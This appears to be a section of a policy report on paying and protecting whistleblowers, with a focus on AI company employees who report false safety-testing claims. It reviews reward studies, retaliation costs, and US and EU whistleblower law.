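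## Field studies and experiments on whether payment brings true reports

The payment records of the SEC and False Claims Act programmes can't show what would have happened without the money, so researchers have to compare similar companies, courts or people that faced different rewards. These comparisons mostly find that payment leads to more reports. The evidence that the extra reports are true is weaker, and none of the studies below tested rewards for claims as technical as those in an AI safety report.

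### Whether companies cheat less

Dodd-Frank applied to all American public companies at almost the same time, so there is no obvious comparison group. Berger and Lee partly solved this problem in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* Before 2010, some states had passed their own False Claims Acts, under which people could be rewarded for reporting fraud at a company the state's pension fund had invested in. Employees of those companies already had some prospect of a reward, so Dodd-Frank should have changed less for them than for employees elsewhere.

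Berger and Lee measured fraud risk using the F-score. According to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work*, scores fell by up to 22% after Dodd-Frank took effect at companies the state laws had not reached, more than at companies those laws already covered. This would be expected if rewards deter fraud, but the F-score estimates risk rather than counting frauds, and some of Dodd-Frank's many other rules may have affected the two groups differently. Wiedman and Zhu also concluded that the whistleblower provisions deterred aggressive accounting, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018), though they too relied on statistical warning signs.

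In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis (2023) measured deterrence in dollars for Medicare, where false bills show up as government spending. Leder-Luis grouped successful qui tam suits by alleged fraud and chose the four groups with settlements above $100 million that the billing data could capture.

For each group, Leder-Luis estimated what Medicare would have spent if nobody had sued. For three of the four groups, the estimate combines other kinds of Medicare spending that had grown similarly, sometimes at a different time. For the last group, it uses hospitals in states where nobody had brought such a suit. The saving is the gap between the estimate and actual spending over the next five years.

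| Alleged fraud | Settlements | Estimated saving over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated extra payments for very costly patients | $923 million | $17.46 billion |
| Botox for unapproved uses | $600 million | None (spending was $42 million higher) |
| Unneeded hospital stays for a spine procedure | $214 million | $281 million |
| Other unneeded hospital admissions | $172 million | $1.22 billion |

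The savings total $18.9 billion, ten times the settlements, but 92% of the savings come from one group. The other three groups together account for about $1.5 billion in savings and about $1 billion in settlements.

The dominant group concerned extra payments that Medicare makes when a patient costs a hospital far more than usual. Hospitals could allegedly collect more of these payments by manipulating their cost reports. Medicare was spending about $500 million a month on them when a whistleblower sued the hospital company Tenet in November 2002, and spending then fell by more than half. The $17.46 billion is calculated as if the payments would otherwise have kept growing. If spending in all four groups would otherwise have stayed level, the total saving would be $5.56 billion, still almost three times the settlements. The formula that hospitals allegedly exploited applied only before 2004,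 so a change in Medicare's own rules may explain part of the fall.

The Botox lawsuits saved no money, possibly because regulators approved the drug for migraines about two months after its maker settled. The whistleblowers had reported that use as unapproved.

These are among the largest successful cases, so they are weak evidence about an average suit. The study also estimates only what happened after people sued, not how many would have come forward without a reward or what the government would have found alone. Still, the suits cost the public little, since Leder-Luis estimates that the government spent less than $108.5 million in total on health care qui tam suits in 2018.

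### Whether larger rewards bring better suits

The most direct field evidence on rewards comes from Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*. They studied 5,138 qui tam suits from 1994 to 2012 and used three rulings by federal appeals courts as a natural experiment. Each ruling made suits more valuable to whistleblowers, but only in the part of the country that the court covers:

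- In 1994 the Ninth Circuit limited the government's power to block a settlement in a suit it had declined to join.
- In 2002 the Eighth Circuit let damages exceed the amount alleged in the original complaint.
- In 2007 the Seventh Circuit allowed penalties far larger than the damages.

The authors compared the change in the affected district courts with the change in other courts over the same years. The affected courts received 6.9% more suits. An average district court in the sample received only about three a year, so the increase was roughly one extra suit per court every four or five years.

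With larger rewards, the government investigated the average suit 36.5% longer. If the rewards had mainly attracted baseless suits, it should have dismissed more of them quickly. The share of suits that the government joined rose by 3.2%, and the share that settled by 3% (both apparently percentage points). Suits in other courts didn't decline, so whistleblowers don't seem to have simply moved their cases to where the rewards were larger.

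These results are encouraging, but they don't prove that the claims in the extra suits were true. A company that faces larger damages has more reason to settle even a weak case. The 1994 ruling also gave the government a new reason to join suits, since it could no longer veto a bad settlement without joining. To check whether the government had become more active in general, Dey and colleagues looked at fraud suits it filed without a whistleblower and found much smaller effects. That check can't rule out a change in how the government treated qui tam suits in particular. The data also omit about 2,500 suits from those years that were still under seal.

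Qui tam suits succeed more often than the 5% used in the earlier worked example. Leder-Luis counted 3,269 completed health care suits, of which 35.7% recovered money. But suits are screened much more heavily than tips, because a lawyer has to agree to take them, often for a share of the proceeds. An AI employee who found a willing lawyer might reasonably expect better odds than one who submitted a tip on an agency's website.

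Rewards are only worth paying if insiders' information improves enforcement. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) compared cases of false financial reporting with and without an employee whistleblower. When there was a whistleblower, regulators began proceedings sooner, companies received higher penalties, and executives received longer prison sentences.

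An earlier version of the study, *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2015), estimates the size of these differences. It covers 1,133 enforcement actions between 1978 and 2012, of which 145 involved a whistleblower. After adjusting for the seriousness of the violation and the type of company, it found that penalties against companies were $77 million higher in the whistleblower cases and prison sentences were almost 22 months longer. If whistleblowers accounted for the whole difference, the extra $77 million would cover a 30% award in any case with a total penalty below about $257 million.

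But in the earlier version, enforcement took about ten months longer when a whistleblower was involved. This could be consistent with the later finding that proceedings began sooner, since an insider may help investigators start early and then give them more to investigate. The two versions also cover different periods.

Call and colleagues studied the value of inside information more than the effect of paying for it. They identified whistleblowers partly from complaints of retaliation that employees filed between 2002 and 2010, before the SEC's current programme began. Their results also cover only cases that regulators pursued, which leaves out every false or useless tip. Employees may also be more likely to speak up about the worst frauds, in ways that the adjustments don't capture.

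### Payment in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can see every violation and every decision to stay silent. Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, put 505 participants into groups of five and gave each person 100 points, worth €5. One player could gain 20 points by making a choice that also gave 20 to a second player, took 40 from a third and left the other two unaffected. One of the unaffected players acted as the authority, who could punish the wrongdoer but learned of the violation only if somebody reported it. Reporting cost six points, or 30 cents.

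The researchers then compared groups that had no incentive to report with groups that had a reward for reporting, a fine for silence, or a plain instruction that players must report. The table shows the share of players who reported.

| Incentive | All players | Gained from the misconduct | Unaffected | Lost from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Instruction to report | 55% | 47% | 41% | 76% |
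| Reward of 10 points | 77% | 44% | 88% | 100% |
| Reward of 50 points | 89% | 78% | 94% | 94% |
| Fine of 10 points | 91% | 87% | 93% | 93% |
| Fine of 50 points | 94% | 94% | 89% | 100% |

Most victims reported without payment, so the incentives mattered more for the other players. The players who gained from the misconduct are probably the best comparison for AI employees, whose shares may be worth more if the public believes a false safety claim. Only 12% of these players reported without an incentive. A small reward raised this to 44% and a large one to 78%. The size of the reward seemed to matter only for these players, although each figure for a type of player is based on just 15 to 18 people.

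Fines did better than rewards overall, but they would be hard to use against hidden wrongdoing. To fine an engineer for staying silent about a shortened safety test, an authority would first have to learn that the test had been shortened and that the engineer knew. A reward gives the engineer a reason to come forward. An instruction to report is weaker but costs almost nothing, and among players who gained from the misconduct it worked about as well as the small reward. An AI law could require people to report false safety claims and also pay those who do.

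Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, used a game that more closely resembled a workplace. Some of the 471 participants worked in "firms" of one manager and two employees. After team exercises designed to create some loyalty, the manager could increase the firm's earnings by breaking the law, at the expense of participants who played the public. Each employee decided in advance whether to report a manager who did so. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7, and in half the conditions it also earned the employee a $5 reward.

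The researchers also varied whether the public knew that it was losing money, and whether it could send whistleblowers a smiling or frowning face.

| Conditions | Employees who would report without a reward | With a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of its loss, no faces | 19% | 59% |
| Public unaware of its loss, faces allowed | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of its loss, no faces | 23% | 21% |
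| Public aware of its loss, faces allowed | 18% | 57% |

The reward at least tripled reporting in three of the four conditions. A false claim about AI testing is most like the conditions in which the public doesn't know it has lost anything. In those conditions, the prospect of public judgement seemed to discourage reporting, presumably because employees expected the public to see them as disloyal. If that holds outside the laboratory, confidentiality could matter more for someone who reports a skipped test than for someone who reports an obvious injury.

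Neither experiment provides good evidence that rewards deter misconduct. In Butler and colleagues' game, fewer managers broke the law when employees could earn a reward, but only 8% of all 103 managers did so, and the difference could easily be due to chance. In Schmolke and Utikal's game, misconduct was more common with the large reward than with no incentive (about six of 18 players against one of 17), though that difference could also be due to chance.

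### Money and moral motives

Many people report wrongdoing because they think they should, and payment could weaken that motive. In the earlier formula, an expected reward of $0.5 million would make a report less likely if it reduced m, the value of doing the right thing, by more than $0.5 million.

Schmolke and Utikal describe a 2010 survey experiment in which Feldman and Lobel asked participants to imagine discovering fraud by their employer under different laws. The laws either protected people who reported, paid them a high or low reward, required them to report, or fined them for silence. People with a strong internal motive to report gave much the same answer whatever the law. Those with a weak one were most willing to report when the reward or fine was high. A low reward is risky because it may displace some of the moral motive without offering enough money to make up for it.

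The differences between the laws were fairly small, however, and participants were only predicting their own behaviour. They also expected to report more readily than other people would, which suggests that some overstated their willingness. When Schmolke and Utikal offered actual money, even the small reward increased reporting. But that reward exceeded the cost of reporting, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a still smaller one would reduce reporting.

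Butler and colleagues found no sign that money made public approval less effective. The one condition in which their reward did nothing is harder to explain. Employees there knew that the public could see its own loss, but they couldn't receive any approval for reporting it. Butler and colleagues suggest that money may have displaced a stronger moral motive, but they had not designed the experiment to test that, and the two figures rest on fewer than 50 employees in total.

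A field experiment provides stronger evidence that payment can do harm. Fiorin (2021), in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, let 2,040 employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance. Only some could earn money for reporting an absence. Separately, Fiorin gave some employees examples of the penalties that absent colleagues might face. Payment could backfire when employees thought their reports would have consequences, apparently because they objected to earning money by harming a colleague.

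AI employees might feel the same about a manager they know. In the 300-hour case, an evaluator who reports the shortened test also exposes the person who approved it. But a reward programme mainly penalises the company, and a dangerous model could hurt far more people than a report could. So the Afghan result seems a better warning against small payments for informing on co-workers than against large ones for exposing an employer. It does suggest that an AI programme should direct its penalties at companies and senior managers, so that employees who report don't appear to profit from a colleague's dismissal.

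*Hijacking the Moral Imperative* describes another experiment, in which an incentive programme discouraged reporting in some contexts, compared with having no programme. In an experiment with office workers and managers, Scheetz and Wall found that knowing about the Dodd-Frank rewards appeared to make participants more inclined to delay reporting. Follow-up interviews suggested that people were unsure whether an award depended on the size of the fraud or of the sanction.

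Someone who believes that the fraud must reach $1 million to earn a reward has a reason to let it grow. At an AI developer, the equivalent mistake would be to wait until the company had released the model, believing that reporting a false claim in a draft earned nothing. That belief might be correct under a programme that pays only for violations, since a company that fixes its draft has not published the false claim. A programme could remove this reason to wait by paying something for reports that stop a false statement before publication, although there would be no sanction to fund the payment.

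### Reports inside the company

Companies often object that rewards encourage employees to go straight to the government with problems that managers could have fixed. The court records that Dey and colleagues collected allow a partial test. In 1,335 suits by employees, 897 of the 1,666 whistleblowers (54%) had clearly complained inside the company first. Most of them had gone to a direct supervisor or senior management, and very few had used a hotline. All 1,666 could hope for a reward, and the False Claims Act doesn't require an internal complaint.

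When the court rulings made rewards larger, the share of suits that began with an internal complaint didn't fall. The 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 1.5 percentage points to a rise of 3.3, so a large decline is unlikely. The result fits a small descriptive study from 2010, cited by Dey and colleagues, in which Kesselheim and colleagues found that nearly all insiders had first tried to fix the problem internally.

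The test relies on court records, which omit most internal reports that worked, because an employee whose complaint persuades the company to correct its bills usually has no reason to sue. If larger rewards led some of these employees to sue at once, their suits would lower the measured share, but employees who stopped complaining altogether would not appear in the records. The rulings also only increased existing rewards, so they may not have reached the level at which internal reporting collapses in Iwasaki's model.

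About 30% of the suits that employees filed without first complaining internally settled, compared with 25% of those that followed an internal complaint, and the average settlement was about $15 million in both groups. An agency would therefore be unwise to treat a tip as suspect just because the employee hadn't told a manager first.

The whistleblowers also said that their companies ignored 60% of the allegations they raised internally, tried to cover up 10%, and opened an investigation into only 6%. These complaints all ended in lawsuits, so companies' usual response is presumably better.

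A second game run by Schmolke and Utikal helps explain why employees might skip the internal channel. They varied whether the authority that received the report had itself gained or lost from the misconduct. Among players who had lost from it, 76% reported to an authority that had also lost, but only 41% reported to one that had gained. Players expected an authority that had gained to punish the wrongdoer less, and it did. A manager whose bonus depends on releasing a model on time is much like the authority that had gained. A developer that wants to hear about skipped tests before outsiders do may need to send complaints to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the release.

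### The British debate

American and European governments have drawn different conclusions about rewards. Bigus and Momsen (2023) review the theory, evidence and law in America and Europe and conclude that rewards strengthen incentives to expose misconduct but may have unwanted side effects. They add that protection against retaliation can attract unfounded claims too.

When Parliament asked Britain's financial regulators for their opinion in 2014, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority jointly opposed rewards. They argued, among other things, that no empirical evidence showed incentives increasing the number or quality of reports. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler and colleagues call this incorrect and cite a 2018 reply by Nyreröd and Spagnolo. Spagnolo co-wrote both papers, so the two criticisms are not independent.

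The regulators overstated their case even in 2014, because Dyck and colleagues had already published their health care comparison, which suggested the opposite. Most of the better evidence came later, including the studies of the three court rulings and of Medicare spending. Quebec's securities regulator was also sceptical. In 2016 it declined to introduce a reward scheme, on the ground that there was too little evidence that money produced "more or better tips", while Ontario's regulator introduced one, as Schmolke and Utikal recount. The results from the three court rulings make Quebec's position much harder to defend on the number of reports than on their quality.

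Not all British authorities have opposed rewards. In 2014, the Competition and Markets Authority had a policy of paying informants who reported cartels. More recently, the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, has begun offering informants a share of the tax it recovers in large cases.

### From overbilling to AI safety tests

Payment usually increases reporting in both field studies and experiments, but the size of the increase varies greatly. In Schmolke and Utikal's game, a reward of 50 cents raised reporting from 33% to 77%, while the three court rulings raised the number of suits by only 6.9%. The game introduced a reward, whereas the rulings enlarged an existing one. Players also received their money the same day and risked only a few cents, while a real whistleblower may wait years for an uncertain payment and lose a career in the meantime. The experiments are therefore a much better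 guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

The amounts in the field data are also hard to apply to AI companies. Dey and colleagues estimate that a whistleblower in their sample could expect about $140,000, allowing for the chance of failure. That is almost three years' pay for a typical employee of an American public company, but only about three months' pay for an Anthropic engineer on the median pay that Ganz and Koch cite. Offering AI staff the same dollar amounts would therefore give them a much weaker incentive than the one in the study.

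Neither experiment can show whether rewards attract false reports, because both made false reports impossible. In Schmolke and Utikal's game, a report revealed what the other player had done. In Butler and colleagues' game, employees could report only a manager who had broken the law. The field studies include weak accusations, but their measure of an accusation's quality is whether the government joined the suit or the company settled. That measure is more reliable for Medicare fraud, where an investigator can compare a bill with a patient's records, than it would be for a dispute over whether a safety test used "the strongest available methods".

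Researchers could test rewards on technical claims fairly cheaply. They could give AI evaluators a published safety report and the matching logs, and pay them for reporting false statements. Some safety reports would be accurate, some would misstate the hours of testing, and some would make an arguable claim about the quality of the testing. A panel of experts who hadn't seen the answers would decide which accusations to uphold. By varying the reward, the researchers could see whether extra money brought more true accusations or more mistaken ones. They could also measure how often the panel was wrong, because in Buccirossi and colleagues' model rewards can't favour true reports if errors are too common. The evaluators would not be risking their jobs, so the experiment would be a better test of how accurate paid reports are than of how many people would dare to make them.

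## Retaliation and the laws meant to prevent it

An employee who accuses a real developer may lose their job, unlike the evaluators in such an experiment. The earlier worked example used a 60% chance of retaliation and a loss of $3 million. Most people who sue over fraud report some retaliation, though the average financial loss seems to be smaller than the famous cases suggest. Several laws forbid retaliation, but they mostly work by compensating people afterwards, and employees rarely win a formal ruling.

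### What whistleblowers lose

Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, interviewed 26 of the 42 whistleblowers they could identify from 17 qui tam suits against drug companies. The suits settled between 2001 and 2009, and the Justice Department helped the researchers find them. Of the 22 whistleblowers who had worked for the company they accused, 18 said it had pressured them. Five said they lost their jobs, and five said they were blackballed elsewhere. Four described attempts to win them over, including a bribe.

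At least eight of the 22 insiders described the financial consequences as devastating. One had to sell two houses and lost several cars and a retirement fund. All 26 relators eventually received money, with a median of $3 million after tax and legal fees, but most thought this was small compared with the time they had spent and the damage to their careers. Their cases took almost five years on average, and only two of the 22 still worked in the drug industry afterwards. Even so, 22 of the 26 relators felt that what they had done was important.

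Some of the retaliation would have been hard to prove. After complaining, one relator was given a sales territory where the doctors were more difficult and farther away. A manager could later cite poor sales as the reason for dismissing someone in that position. An AI developer could similarly cut an evaluator's computing time and then criticise how little the evaluator had finished.

*How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, a larger study by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, is less bleak. It examined up to 1,168 people who sued under the False Claims Act. According to the employees' lawsuits, companies fired them in more than a third of cases, harassed them in about 16% and threatened them in about 10%. Only 21% of cases involved no retaliation. But the researchers found career profiles for 89 whistleblowers, who took about a year on average to find a new job. In 52% of cases, the new job was at least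 as good as the old one.

Both studies probably overstate how often whistleblowers suffer retaliation, because an employee whose company responds well has little reason to sue. Only six of Kesselheim's 26 relators had set out to bring a qui tam suit. Some of the others learned about qui tam suits when they went to a lawyer about unfair treatment at work.

Dey and colleagues also compared whistleblowers with similar people at the same companies. The whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3% to 8.6% lower, or $5,500 to $6,500 a year, even ten years after the suit. The researchers estimated each person's income from the median in their neighbourhood, so they would have missed a pay cut that didn't make someone move. Rank-and-file employees bore most of the losses, while managers seemed to lose little.

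These figures imply an income of about $75,000. A year without work and ten years of lower pay would cost roughly $130,000 to $140,000, close to the $140,000 reward that the average whistleblower in the study could expect. At the $557,000 median pay for Anthropic engineers that Ganz and Koch cite, the same percentages give a loss of about $1 million. The $3 million loss in the worked example is worse than average but plausible. Eight years on, 42% of the whistleblowers in Dey and colleagues' study worked in a different industry, and an AI researcher who had to leave the industry would probably lose much more than 8% of their pay.

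### Whether people report more when they have less to lose

If fear of dismissal keeps people quiet, making dismissal less costly should produce more reports. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested this using large increases in unemployment benefits. When benefits rose, employees sent the regulator more complaints about workplace safety. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints must have been true. The effect was concentrated in companies with weak internal controls and poor employee relations, where retaliation is more likely.

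Dahl and Knepper (2022) studied the reverse situation in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* North Carolina cut its unemployment benefits sharply after the 2007–2009 recession, and women there then became more selective about which cases of sexual harassment they reported. The measure of selectivity rose by 7 percentage points, or 30%, compared with nearby states, according to Equitable Growth, a research organisation. Dahl and Knepper infer that more victims were staying silent.

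Legal protection also appears to prevent harm. American employers can usually dismiss people for any reason, but many states have made an exception for employees who report wrongdoing or claim compensation for an injury. *Legal Protection against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) found that the exception substantially reduced injuries and explained 14% of the fall in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994. Some of that effect may have come from compensation claims, which made accidents more expensive for employers, rather than from whistleblowing.

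These studies support the economic models' assumption that people report more when they would lose less from retaliation. But none of the studies involved highly paid engineers. Unemployment benefits would replace only a tiny part of an engineer's income, so an AI company's employees would need much more financial protection.

### How an employee proves retaliation

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids publicly traded companies and their contractors to punish employees for reporting suspected securities fraud. Many later laws and proposals copy its two-step test. First, the employee must show that the report was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal or other punishment. The employer then loses unless it can show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing anyway.

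Suppose the log engineer in the 300-hour case complains in March that the safety report overstates the testing, and the company dismisses the engineer in layoffs in May. If a manager mentioned the complaint in a message while choosing whom to dismiss, that message would probably satisfy the first step. The company could still win by showing that it had decided in February to close the engineer's whole team.

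Much can depend on the exact meaning of "contributing factor", as the case of Trevor Murray, a strategist at the bank UBS, shows. Murray complained that he was being pressured to skew his research, and UBS let him go in a round of job cuts five to six months later. A jury awarded him $653,300 in back pay and $250,000 for non-economic harm, and he was also owed $1.77 million in legal costs, according to the law firm Miller Nash.

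The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, threw out the verdict because the judge hadn't required proof that UBS intended to retaliate. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled in *Murray v. UBS* that employees don't need to prove this. A manager can therefore break the law by moving a whistleblower to another job to calm the rest of the team, even if the manager bears the whistleblower no ill will.

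Murray still lost his award. ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to revive UBS retaliation lawsuit* (2025) explains that the Second Circuit found another fault in the judge's instructions, which defined a contributing factor as one that "tended to affect in any way" the dismissal. The appeals court held that the complaint must actually have helped cause the dismissal. It sent the case back to the trial judge, and in November 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Murray's appeal. Murray argued that at least ten federal appeals courts use the broader definition, so an engineer in San Francisco may find retaliation easier to prove than one in New York.

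### Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank

An employee who is punished for reporting securities fraud may have claims under both Sarbanes-Oxley and the Dodd-Frank Act, which also created the SEC's reward programme. Dodd-Frank is more generous but covers fewer people. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service and the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney (*U.S. Supreme Court Adopts Narrow View of "Whistleblower" Under Dodd-Frank*).

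| | Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Is an internal report enough? | Yes | No, the employee must report to the SEC |
| Deadline for a claim | 180 days | Six years |
| Where the claim starts | Labor Department | Federal court |
| Back pay | Actual loss, with interest | Double, with interest |

The first row comes from *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). The Supreme Court decided that Dodd-Frank didn't protect Paul Somers because he had reported suspected securities violations to senior managers but not to the SEC.

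This fits badly with the SEC's reward rules, which let the log engineer complain inside the company first. If the engineer then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats the report as made on the date of the internal complaint. But if the company fires the engineer on day 30, before the SEC has heard anything, the engineer may still qualify for a reward but can't claim double back pay. If the company isn't publicly traded, Sarbanes-Oxley may not help either. The engineer is safest telling the manager and the SEC on the same day, but that gives the company less time to correct the mistake itself.

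### How often employees win

An employee who files a retaliation complaint under Sarbanes-Oxley starts with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which investigates most federal retaliation claims for the Labor Department. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) covers every decision from the law's first three years. OSHA found for the employee in 13 of the 361 cases it resolved (3.6%), and administrative judges did so in six of the 93 appeals they heard. By June 2010 the department had upheld 25 claims and dismissed 1,066, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2010).

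More recent figures for formal rulings look similar, but many employees settle. The table adds up the Sarbanes-Oxley outcomes that OSHA published for fiscal years 2018 to 2023.

| Outcome | Complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA found for the employee | 9 | 1.1% |
| Settled | 156 | 19.4% |
| Dismissed | 466 | 58.0% |
| Employee took the case to federal court | 89 | 11.1% |
| Withdrawn | 83 | 10.3% |

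About one in five employees therefore got something, which is much better than the 1% or 2% that critics of the law might quote. The figures don't include settlement sizes or the outcomes of cases that went to court.

Moberly blames employees' losses more on the decision-makers, while employers' lawyers blame weak complaints. OSHA rejected about two-thirds of cases on legal grounds, without deciding whether the company had retaliated. Some employees had missed the deadline, which was then only 90 days. Others had reported fraud in general rather than securities fraud, so mentioning investors could help an engineer who complains about a false safety report.

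When OSHA did consider the cause of the punishment, it found for the employee 10.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the judges. Moberly concludes that OSHA was applying the burden of proof wrongly. That may be right, but the judges' figure is based on at most about ten cases, since they found for only six employees in all. An audit by the department's inspector general, described in Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA’s whistleblower program*, also found problems with OSHA's investigations, about 80% of which had missed at least one essential step in the year to October 2009.

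OSHA's whistleblower staff also fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, while new cases rose above their recent average, according to Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*. The administration has proposed moving 38 of the remaining staff to a new office that would handle retaliation claims under laws other than the main workplace safety act, including Sarbanes-Oxley.

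### California's two laws

Most frontier AI employees in the United States work in California, where section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects people who report a violation of any law, either to the government or inside the company. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls it the most important existing protection for these employees. Ganz and Koch see another advantage in California law, which presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. That presumption would help the log engineer, who was dismissed two months after complaining, but not someone in Murray's position.

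Section 1102.5 doesn't cover warnings about dangers that break no law. SB 53, which took effect at the start of 2026, fills part of this gap. It protects employees who report a reasonable belief that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways. SB 53 also protects reports that the developer has broken SB 53 itself, for instance by making a false statement about catastrophic risk. But it protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who keeps the logs may not qualify, though an evaluator who tests for biological weapons should.

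Critics think SB 53 is much too narrow. Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg, lawyers at a firm that represents whistleblowers, argue in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) that few dangers will reach the law's catastrophic threshold. They also object that SB 53, unlike other California laws, doesn't explicitly let whistleblowers recover lost income or compensation for distress. Winshell reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify for protection.

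The Institute for Law & AI made a similar criticism of an earlier version of the bill, which set the threshold at 100 people. The institute imagined a developer releasing a model after tests showed it could give terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives, and lying about the results. An employee who reported this would probably have had no protection, because conventional explosives weren't on the bill's list of dangers.

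There are two good replies to the critics. First, SB 53 won approval from some prominent opponents of SB 1047, the broader AI bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, and might have lost it with a bolder whistleblower section. Second, a very broad law could let companies acquire their rivals' secrets by hiring their employees and calling the disclosures whistleblowing.

The other reply matters more for false safety claims. SB 53 made some false claims violations of state law, and it works alongside section 1102.5. Section 1102.5 should therefore protect employees who report such a violation, whatever their job, and offer them its better remedies. The log engineer could rely on it even if SB 53's own whistleblower section excludes them.

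This doesn't help the employee in the explosives example much, because a lie about that danger may not break SB 53. It also leaves out people who aren't employees. A contractor or an outside testing firm may know how long a test lasted, so Ganz and Koch want AI laws to cover anyone who assesses these risks for a developer.

### The European Union

Since November 2025, the EU's AI Office, which supervises the largest AI models, has had a confidential online tool that whistleblowers can use to report breaches of the EU's AI Act anonymously. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which bans retaliation and requires employers to justify any punishment, was due to cover such reports from August 2026. Ganz and Koch note that the directive also requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give the whistleblower substantive feedback within three months, whereas someone who tips off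 the SEC may hear nothing for years. They argue that people often stay silent because they expect nobody to act.

The directive doesn't offer rewards. It also depends on the national laws of EU countries, so it is much more useful to an engineer in Paris than to one in San Francisco. The engineer in San Francisco could send the AI Office the same report but would probably have to rely on American law for protection against being fired.

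### Bills before Congress

No federal law specifically protects AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to change that. According to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report to their managers, federal agencies or Congress. A successful claim could bring reinstatement, double back pay and damages, and a company couldn't use an employment contract to take these rights away.

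The bill covers reports that a company has broken federal law, that its security is weak enough for someone to steal its technology, or that it has failed to deal with a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. This is much broader than SB 53's catastrophic threshold. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the break-in at Hugging Face. It is unclear whether current law would have protected that person for warning the government, but the bill would.

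The bill would do less for someone who reports a false process claim. It doesn't currently cover companies that fail to follow their own safety procedures, though Luskin wants it to. An employee who reported a shortened test would have to show that they reasonably believed the company had broken a federal law or left a real danger unaddressed. A breach of SB 53 wouldn't be enough by itself, because it is a state law.

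The bill offers no reward. Luskin says Congress usually creates rewards only when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it has not done for AI. Without such standards, there would often be no federal penalty from which to pay a reward.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, contains its own version. All three were still proposals in August, when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about them.

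### Pressures on AI employees

Even a strong general law may miss some of the things that keep AI employees quiet, such as the equity in their pay. Ganz and Koch put equity at 44–57% of pay for Anthropic engineers. An engineer on the median salary who is dismissed with two years of shares still to vest would lose roughly $490,000 to $635,000 in equity, even if the shares never rose in value. Courts would probably count lost equity as part of back pay, but existing laws don't explicitly include it. The parties could also argue for years about what shares in a fast-growing company were worth. Ganz and Koch therefore want AI laws to name equity as something employees can recover.

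A company may also be tempted to use shares to bargain with former employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company.

Visas create a more urgent problem. Many AI employees in the United States are foreign citizens whose right to stay depends on their job. Someone on an H-1B visa, the usual one for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another employer, change status or leave. An employee who files a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint must wait 180 days for a decision before going to federal court, so they might have to leave the country before any judge has looked at the case. Ganz and Koch propose letting whistleblowers stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe the conduct they reported took place.

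Many employment contracts also require employees to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. This keeps accusations out of public view, so colleagues who noticed the same false claim may never learn that someone else complained. Sarbanes-Oxley bans such clauses for the claims it covers, and the federal AI proposals would too.

Reporting problems is often part of a safety employee's job. If an evaluator writes to a manager, "We did 60 hours, not the 300 in the draft," the company may later argue that this was ordinary work rather than whistleblowing, and some states' laws allow that argument. The people most likely to notice a false process claim could therefore have the weakest protection. Ganz and Koch recommend that AI laws cover reports made as part of normal duties.

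### Taking documents as proof

An employee with copies of the test logs is more convincing than one who only remembers them, but copying them could break a confidentiality agreement or trade secret law. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do it only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer could probably give a lawyer logs showing that the 300-hour claim is false. The Act would not protect the engineer for giving the logs to a journalist, or for using them to warn the government about something dangerous but legal.

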